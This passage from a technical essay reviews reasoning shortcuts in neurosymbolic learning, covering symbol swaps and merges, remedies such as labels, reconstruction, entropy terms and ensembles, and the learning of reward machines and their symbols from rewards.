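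An ablation on the same boards, which removed one component at a time, is harder to interpret. Without the prototypes in its search, the system still named 90% of the digits correctly. No method without labels could do that reliably in a task with this symmetry, so this variant must have used the labeled pictures in some other way. Galván-López and colleagues call removing the prototypes the most damaging change, but in their own results accuracy fell further, to 73%, when the system kept only one candidate assignment per board.

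Labels help less in real scenes. The 2023 study also used driving images with 21 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the road is clear, and four actions to predict.

| DeepProbLog with | Actions, F1 | Concepts, F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| nothing added | 71.4% | 39.4% |
| entropy | 72.1% | 48.1% |
| concept labels | 68.2% | 60.5% |
| concept labels and entropy | 68.3% | 61.7% |

Labels improved the concepts considerably but made the actions slightly worse. A network trained on full concept labels alone reached only 60.3%, so most of the remaining error probably comes from the images and the annotations. For example, Marconato and colleagues found that many images lacked the annotations needed to explain a left turn. Large pretrained models could supply labels more cheaply, but according to the overview, they sometimes misidentify even basic visual concepts.

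The LTLZinc training procedure for temporal formulas also uses labels, first training its grounder on labeled images. In reinforcement learning, *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) grounds reward machines from a limited amount of data. The environment provides no rewards, and the reward machine computes them from the labeling function's output. A wrongly grounded symbol would therefore change what the agent is rewarded for, whereas the agents in the earlier sections receive true rewards and can use them to correct their symbols.

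A few labels would be easy to add to those agents. The matrix recursion accepts any symbol probabilities, so prototypes could replace the grounder's last layer without changing anything else. In a grid with a fixed layout and one item of each kind, five labeled pictures would cover every symbol. If the rooms look different from each other, the agent might need labels from each one.

### Reconstruction and contrast

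A reconstruction loss adds a second network, the decoder, trained to redraw the picture from the grounder's output. If the grounder outputs "gem" for both the pickaxe and the gem, that output doesn't determine which one to draw. Marconato and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, minimizing this loss rules out every merge. It doesn't rule out swaps, because the decoder can learn to draw a pickaxe for "gem" and a gem for "pickaxe".

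Pictures differ in more than their symbols, so the decoder also receives extra variables for style, such as handwriting. These variables must not reveal the symbol, which is hard to ensure in practice. In a grid with a fixed layout, for example, the pictures differ only in the robot's position, which also determines the symbol. The extra variables would have to encode that position for the decoder to redraw the many different empty cells. The decoder could then redraw the pictures without the grounder's output, and merging symbols would not increase the reconstruction error.

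On the even and odd digits, reconstruction alone left every system's digit score near zero and lowered Logic Tensor Networks' score on the sums by 22 points. The 2026 overview overstates the method's effect by marking it as preventing all shortcuts on the digit-addition family of tasks, since the overview's own text gives an example of a shortcut that survives it. Reconstruction also needs a larger model, and in street scenes it may need outlines of the objects to separate a pedestrian from the background. The evidence for reconstruction comes from static digit tasks.

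Contrastive learning serves the same purpose without a decoder. It trains the network to assign the same concepts to altered copies of one picture and different concepts to different pictures. Marconato and colleagues consider it easier to train than reconstruction, but it has no formal guarantee. It would need some changes in the grid world, because if 90% of the pictures show empty cells, then 81% of random pairs show two empty cells, and the standard loss would train the network to assign them different concepts.

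### Processing objects separately

Applying the same network to each object separately prevents it from renaming whole combinations of objects, as in the earlier example with two bits. In the 2023 study, this had a large effect on tasks where the training set contained every combination. The table shows what share of 30 nearly perfect models had learned a shortcut.

| Task | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks | All three, with separate processing |
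| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| parity of three bits | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| sum of two digits | 96.7% | 82.9% | 100% | 0% |

The parity result depends on the number of bits. A network that processes all three bits together can replace each of the eight combinations with any of the four that have the same parity, so 4⁸ = 65,536 maps fit. If the network processes each bit separately, only the correct map fits, because flipping all three bits changes the parity. In the two-bit example, the map that swaps 0 and 1 also fit because flipping both bits leaves the parity unchanged.

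All the models in the experiment on even and odd digits used separate processing and still failed. Grounders for temporal tasks already have this benefit, since they process each picture separately.

Some reinforcement learning studies also process parts of a picture separately. In the 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues discuss two, one by Badreddine and Spranger and one by Amador and Gierasimczuk, in which an agent collects shapes for immediate rewards. Both divide the picture into 25 patches, one per grid cell, and classify each patch separately. Shortcuts did not appear in either study, but one also used pretrained shape detectors and the other added knowledge of how the environment works. Outside a grid, the objects have to be found first, and errors in that step add noise.

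*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) links each network output to exactly one logical atom and encodes rules and constraints in a single matrix. On variants of the handwritten-digit tasks, this method reduced shortcuts significantly compared with methods that use soft probability distributions. The link determines which atom each output belongs to but not which pictures activate that output, so the method should not be able to break an exact swap by itself.

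### Pressure to use every name

An entropy term penalizes a grounder that neglects some of its names. For a single choice among m symbols, the penalty is

1 − H(p̄) / ln m, with H(p̄) = −Σ_j p̄_j ln p̄_j

where p̄ is the average of the grounder's outputs over many pictures. The penalty is zero when the grounder uses all names equally often and 1 when it uses only one. It is cheap to compute, but no theorem shows that it reduces the number of shortcuts. In the digit experiment, it raised the digit score of Logic Tensor Networks from 0.3% to 53.9% and did nothing for the other two systems.

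Equal use is the wrong target when most pictures show empty cells. With the 2,000 pictures above, the correct grounder has a penalty of 0.71. Calling both items "gem" raises it only to 0.73, while spreading the empty cells over all five names would reduce it to zero. The term therefore barely discourages merging the two items, but strongly encourages the much worse error of mislabeling empty cells. The rewards in the running example would counteract this error, because an empty cell there must be called "empty". But in the task of visiting the pickaxe, the lava and the door, the grounder could call any number of empty cells "gem" without losing reward.

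A better target would be the true frequency of each symbol, if someone knows it. The overview describes methods by Tsamoura and co-workers that impose known frequencies on a model's predictions, either during or after training. Matching these frequencies could even correct a grounder that swaps two symbols, provided the symbols differ in frequency. If pickaxes appear twice as often as gems, a grounder that swaps them will predict gems twice as often as pickaxes, which doesn't match the target. However, how often an agent encounters each symbol changes with its policy, so the designer would have to keep updating the target.

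The experiments with entropy terms described here all use static tasks.

### Ensembles that report disagreement

A single grounder can be completely confident in the wrong names. BEARS, a method Marconato and colleagues describe in the overview, trains several grounders on the same task and averages their outputs. An extra loss term encourages them to find different solutions. Accurate grounders must agree on any symbol the task determines, but they may give other symbols different names, which makes the average uncertain.

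In the running example, some members would classify the pickaxe as "pickaxe" and others as "gem", but all would agree on the door, the lava and the empty cells. This disagreement would show which two symbols are in doubt without labelled pictures.

Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement. If each member chose between the two groundings independently and at random, five members would all agree in one case out of 16, and ten members in one out of 512. Real members share an architecture and may share a bias, which makes accidental agreement more likely. The extra loss term counteracts this. Marconato and colleagues report that five to ten members are enough in practice, so the method requires roughly five to ten times as much training as a single model.

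An ensemble shows where a label would help most, though it doesn't remove any shortcuts. In the experiments the overview summarizes, asking people to label the concepts the ensemble was most uncertain about worked better than choosing concepts by a single model's uncertainty. A newer method, NeSyDM, replaces the ensemble with a single diffusion model that can represent several groundings at once. It matched or improved on bears in how well its confidence reflected its accuracy and how well it recognized concepts in unfamiliar data.

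These experiments also concern static tasks, and an agent would need to use an ensemble differently. Suppose half the members have the swap and the policy receives their average belief. Whether the robot visits the pickaxe or the gem first, half the members are then in state 1 and half in state 2. The average is the same in both cases, so the policy can't tell which item is missing. The agent should therefore act on one member's belief and use the others only to check the symbols.

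### Is a swap harmless?

The literature disagrees about how much a swap matters. In the 2026 overview, Marconato, Umili and colleagues write that shortcuts in single-task reinforcement learning don't harm performance because they only rename symbols and never merge them. They add that a swap can hurt when the agent reuses its symbols in new tasks.

The conclusion about performance is sound, but the reason is too simple, because some of the counted shortcuts merge symbols. The task F a ∧ F b ∧ G ¬c ∧ G ¬d has eight fitting maps, and four of them give both forbidden objects the same name. These merges also preserve the rewards, so they are just as harmless to the training task.

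In 2024, Umili and colleagues called the number of shortcuts in their tasks relatively low, whereas the overview calls it extremely high. The earlier paper compares it with the number of possible maps, but even one remaining wrong map is a problem for someone who wants to trust the names.

The overview also uses a distinction between discrimination and identification from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who introduced the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Discrimination means giving different things different symbols, while identification means giving each thing the symbol that people intend for it. An agent that swaps the symbols for pickaxe and gem still discriminates perfectly, which is all its one task requires.

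Other uses of the symbols do require identification. Suppose the gem becomes off limits and an engineer adds a monitor that stops the robot whenever the grounder outputs "gem". If the grounder swaps the gem and the pickaxe, the monitor stops the robot at the pickaxe and lets it take the gem. The swap also makes the robot's log record the items in the wrong order. Formal verification can fail too. If a car's "pedestrian" symbol actually responds to red lights, a proof that the car always stops when the symbol is true does not show that it stops for pedestrians.

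In the grid world, a designer can reasonably wait to correct a swap until the names matter, because a swap is only a naming error and one labeled picture is enough to fix it. But the designer has to know that the names need checking, and a swap can go unnoticed when returns are good. Waiting is also harder to justify for merges, which renaming can't repair.

Some errors are much more harmful than others. Marconato and colleagues point out that confusing a red light with a pedestrian is often worse than confusing it with a stop sign, although both errors are weighted equally in the usual counts. They suggest focusing remedies on the most harmful confusions but leave open how to do this. For a temporal task, a designer could start by labeling the symbols that appear in a safety rule.

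## Learning the automaton as well as the symbols

All the methods so far start from a known task, whose formula names the symbols. In *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, Dewidar and Umili remove the formula too. Their agent gets only observations and rewards, so it has to learn the task's rule along with the symbols. Umili and colleagues described this setting in 2024 and called it "pure learning", but they tested only agents with a known machine.

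### What the agent trains

The model uses the same recursion as the fixed machine, but gradient descent now adjusts the transition matrices and the reward matrix as well as the grounder. The designer chooses how many symbols and states the machine has. The number of different reward values comes from experience, so under a sparse reward the model can't include a value for success until the agent first succeeds.

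With five symbols, the transition matrices contain 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 trainable numbers for five states and 5 × 30 × 30 = 4,500 for 30 states. The softmax temperature τ matters here because the matrices are no longer fixed. The model also applies τ to the grounder's outputs to push the grounder toward choosing a single symbol.

Dewidar and Umili set τ to 0.5. At that value, the machine can become nearly deterministic but doesn't have to. A row over five states puts 99% of its weight on one state only if that state's parameter exceeds the other four by about 3.

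### Why no name is better than another

When the automaton is known, its designer has assigned the first transition matrix to "gem", but nothing fixes that assignment when the automaton is learned. Reordering the grounder's outputs and the transition matrices of any solution in the same way only changes the order of the terms in the sum Σ_j p_j(t) [q(t−1) T_j], so every belief, every predicted reward and the loss stay the same.

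The task "reach the gem" shows this with two symbols, gem and empty. State 0 means "not yet" and state 1 means "done". The table compares two versions of the model on an episode in which the agent steps on the gem and gets its reward.

| | Version A | Version B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grounder's outputs for the gem picture | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) |
| First transition matrix, row by row | (0, 1), (0, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 1) |
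| Second transition matrix, row by row | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (0, 1), (0, 1) |
| Belief after the gem | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.1, 0.9) |
| Loss | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Loss with version A's matrices held fixed | 0.11 | 2.30 |

In version A the first output responds to gems, and in version B the second one does. The last row shows what knowing the task contributes. If the designer fixes the matrices so that the first one means "gem", version B's grounder is wrong, and training penalizes and corrects it. If the matrices can change too, they can fit version B's grounder, so training has no error to correct.

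So the learned symbols are just numbered outputs. If someone assigned the five names to the five outputs before training, all the names would be right in only about one run in 120, even if the grounder learned to separate the five objects perfectly. This assumes the random starting weights don't favor any output for any object.

Swapping the labels of symbols, or of states other than the start state, throughout the model gives an equivalent solution. If all the symbols and states in a solution differ, a model with five of each therefore has 5! × 4! = 2,880 equivalent versions of it.

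*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* includes an experiment in which only the names of the machine's states and the labels remain undetermined. Its algorithm learns a reward machine and a labeling function from an expert's behavior in a 4 × 4 grid, without seeing rewards. For a patrol of four rooms, exactly 36 solutions fit the data, and all of them group the cells into the correct rooms. The start state and one label are fixed in advance, which leaves 6 ways to name the other states times 6 ways to name the other labels.

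### Counting again with a free machine

The earlier counts of fitting maps can be repeated for a learned machine. A map now fits if at least one machine gives the right rewards after the renaming. Such a machine exists whenever the map gives different names to any two symbols that the task treats differently, as long as the machine can have enough states.

| Task over five symbols | Maps that fit a known machine | Maps that fit some machine | Of these, maps without a merge |
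| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pickaxe and gem in either order, then door, never lava | 2 | 120 | 120 |
| pickaxe, lava and door in any order | 24 | 240 | 120 |
| never lava or cactus | 108 | 860 | 120 |

In the running example, all 120 maps keep the five objects apart, so a person can correct every name by looking at the pictures. In the avoidance task, 740 of the 860 maps merge at least two objects, which renaming cannot fix. But such maps were about as common when the machine was known (96 of 108). With complete data and a grounder that treats each object consistently, leaving the machine free mostly adds renamings.

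Incomplete data make the problem worse, because a wrong rule and wrong symbols can then compensate for each other. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) calls this a joint reasoning shortcut. The paper studies models that predict concepts from an image and then compute a label from those concepts by a rule, which may also be learned. In one example, a model must tell whether the sum of two digits is odd, but its training data never pair an even first digit with an odd second one. The model can reduce each digit to 0 for even or 1 for odd and learn to subtract the second from the first. This gives the right answer for every training pair but −1 for the missing pairs.

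Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 shortcuts for the same kind of task with the digits 0 to 4 when the rule is given, and about 100,000 when the model learns the rule. Their count excludes solutions that are correct up to renaming.

### Naming the symbols afterwards

"Intended meaning" needs a weaker definition if the symbols start out without names. Bortolotti and colleagues propose one for their models, in which the learned concepts may differ from the true ones by a reordering or another reversible change, such as exchanging "true" and "false", as long as the learned rule undoes that change before it computes the label. Both the concepts and the rule must meet the definition, because a person could name all the symbols correctly and still have an automaton that encodes the wrong task.

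To check a learned reward machine, the designer could first match symbol names to the grounder's outputs on labeled pictures, as with a known task. The designer then uses this matching to encode true symbol sequences, feeds them into the learned matrices, and compares the predicted rewards with the real ones. This tests the learned rule separately from the grounder. It also works if the learned machine has more states than the true one, because it compares only their rewards.

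Bortolotti and colleagues apply a test of this kind to handwritten digits. The table compares DeepProbLog, which is given the correct rule, with a related system that also uses probabilistic logic but learns the rule. The scores are F1 in percent, and the digit scores are computed after the best matching.

| Label to predict | Rule | Labels | Digits | Learned rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
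| sum of two digits | given | 98 | 99 | |
| sum of two digits | learned | 91 | 92 | 90 |
| whether the sum is odd | given | 99 | 43 | |
| whether the sum is odd | learned | 99 | 7 | 50 |

The sums determine the digits well enough for the system to recover both the digits and the rule. On the odd-or-even task, it predicts 99% of the labels correctly, but the digits score 7% and the rule is at chance. Its collapse score of 0.80 corresponds to using only two of the ten digit names, presumably one for even digits and one for odd. I expect a learned reward machine to do the same, merging whatever it doesn't need to distinguish for its task.

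The number of symbols also matters. If the designer allows too few, the grounder has to map different objects to the same symbol. Allowing too many is less of a problem, since a person can give two outputs the same name.

### The grid-world experiment

Dewidar and Umili reused the eight tasks, both kinds of observation and the learning algorithm from the 2024 experiments. They ran five random seeds per task and compared their agent with one that used a two-layer LSTM. The machine had five symbols, the true number, and either 5 or 30 states.

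Dewidar and Umili's agent generally earned more reward than the recurrent network, especially in the avoidance tasks. Images and positions gave similar results. Results were also similar with 5 and 30 states, and they take this to mean that the number of states hardly affects the quality of the model.

Five states are too few to represent two of the eight tasks exactly. Visiting three items in any order takes eight states, and F(a ∧ F b) ∧ F c takes six. If the agent still did as well on these two tasks, it did so without the correct automaton. One possible reason is that the policy receives five probabilities, which can carry more information than the name of a single state.

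The paper reports only training rewards. It gives no symbol accuracy, even after matching, and shows no extracted automaton. Dewidar and Umili call their method "far more explainable" than ordinary deep reinforcement learning because automata are finite and compact. The method could be more explainable, but readers can't judge the explanation without seeing a learned automaton and knowing what its symbols respond to.

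Umili and colleagues went further in earlier work on learning automata from sequences of known symbols. They evaluated the trained matrices at a temperature of 0.00001, which turns them into an ordinary automaton. They counted a run as perfect only if this automaton classified all training, development and test sequences correctly and had the same number of states as the target.

High rewards are some evidence that the agent keeps track of its progress. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) tests this with recurrent agents that try to steer a hidden automaton into an accepting state. The agents see every symbol, so they only have to learn the automaton. The paper then checks whether a linear classifier can recover the automaton's true state from the agent's network.

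One set of tests used permutation automata, in which no symbol leads two different states to the same next state. The classifier failed to recover the state well enough on 86 of 103 such automata. Rewards were weak in most of these cases, and high reward was rare when the classifier failed. The grid-world tasks aren't permutation automata, since "pickaxe" leads from both state 0 and state 1 to state 1, but Allchin found that the classifier can fail on other automata too. The same kind of classifier could test the beliefs of a learned reward machine, regardless of how the machine had numbered its states.

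### Two methods without a grounder

*Detecting Hidden Triggers* (Hyde and Santos, 2024) and Krug and Neider's work on symbolic reward machines also learn a machine without a given labeling function. Both avoid the naming problem by tying transitions directly to observations, which limits the observations they can handle.

| | Fully learnable machine | Hidden triggers | Symbolic reward machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
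| Observations | anything a neural network can process | discrete states that recur exactly | a few numbers with known meanings |
| What changes the machine's state | an unnamed output of the grounder | one specific move between two states | a formula, such as 5 ≤ x < 6 |
| Search method | gradient descent | integer linear programming | a solver for logical and arithmetic constraints |

Hyde and Santos start from conflicts in the rewards. For example, if a robot enters the office twice by exactly the same move and gets a reward only the second time, something earlier in the episode must have made the difference. The solver assigns a machine state to each moment of the recorded episodes so that the same move from the same machine state always has the same result and the same reward. Among the solutions, it picks one in which the fewest moves change the machine's state, and these moves are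 the hidden triggers. It begins with two states and adds another whenever no solution exists. The method is integer linear programming, which optimizes a linear score over whole-number variables, although Dewidar and Umili describe it as inductive logic programming.

A Q-learning agent uses the learned machine while collecting new episodes, and the solver runs again when an episode contradicts the machine. In an office grid, the agent reached optimal performance on all four tasks. The solver took about 0.1 seconds in total for the task of bringing coffee to the office, but about 12,000 seconds for patrolling four rooms.

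Intermediate rewards helped greatly, as they do for a grounder. In a small cooking task, solving took 4 seconds when each stage had its own reward and 1,103 seconds when the whole reward came at the end.

However, the agent could perform optimally without learning a complete machine. When the task was to deliver both coffee and mail, it sometimes learned only one of the two possible orders, which needs fewer states. A trigger is also more specific than a symbol because it marks a particular move as important, so a second coffee machine elsewhere would need its own triggers. The method requires discrete states and actions and deterministic rewards. It could handle the grid-world pictures only if identical pictures recurred, as they do in a grid with a fixed layout.

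Krug and Neider get more general conditions from a template that allows an interval for each variable. Their algorithm, LSRM, starts with a one-state machine. Whenever the machine predicts a wrong reward, the algorithm stores the episode and uses the solver to find new intervals and transitions that fit all the stored episodes. A person with a floor plan can see that a learned condition such as "x between 5 and 6, y between 5 and 6" means the left inner office.

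In the discrete office, the learned and true machines gave the same rewards on every episode that could occur. In the continuous version, the learned intervals had slightly wrong endpoints, with one starting at 4.99995 instead of 5. The policies were optimal in the discrete office and good but not optimal in the continuous one.

This would suit the grid world with positions, where each item occupies a small range of x and y. With images, a single condition would need 24,576 bounds, two for each pixel value, and a gem shifted a few pixels to the left could fall outside them.
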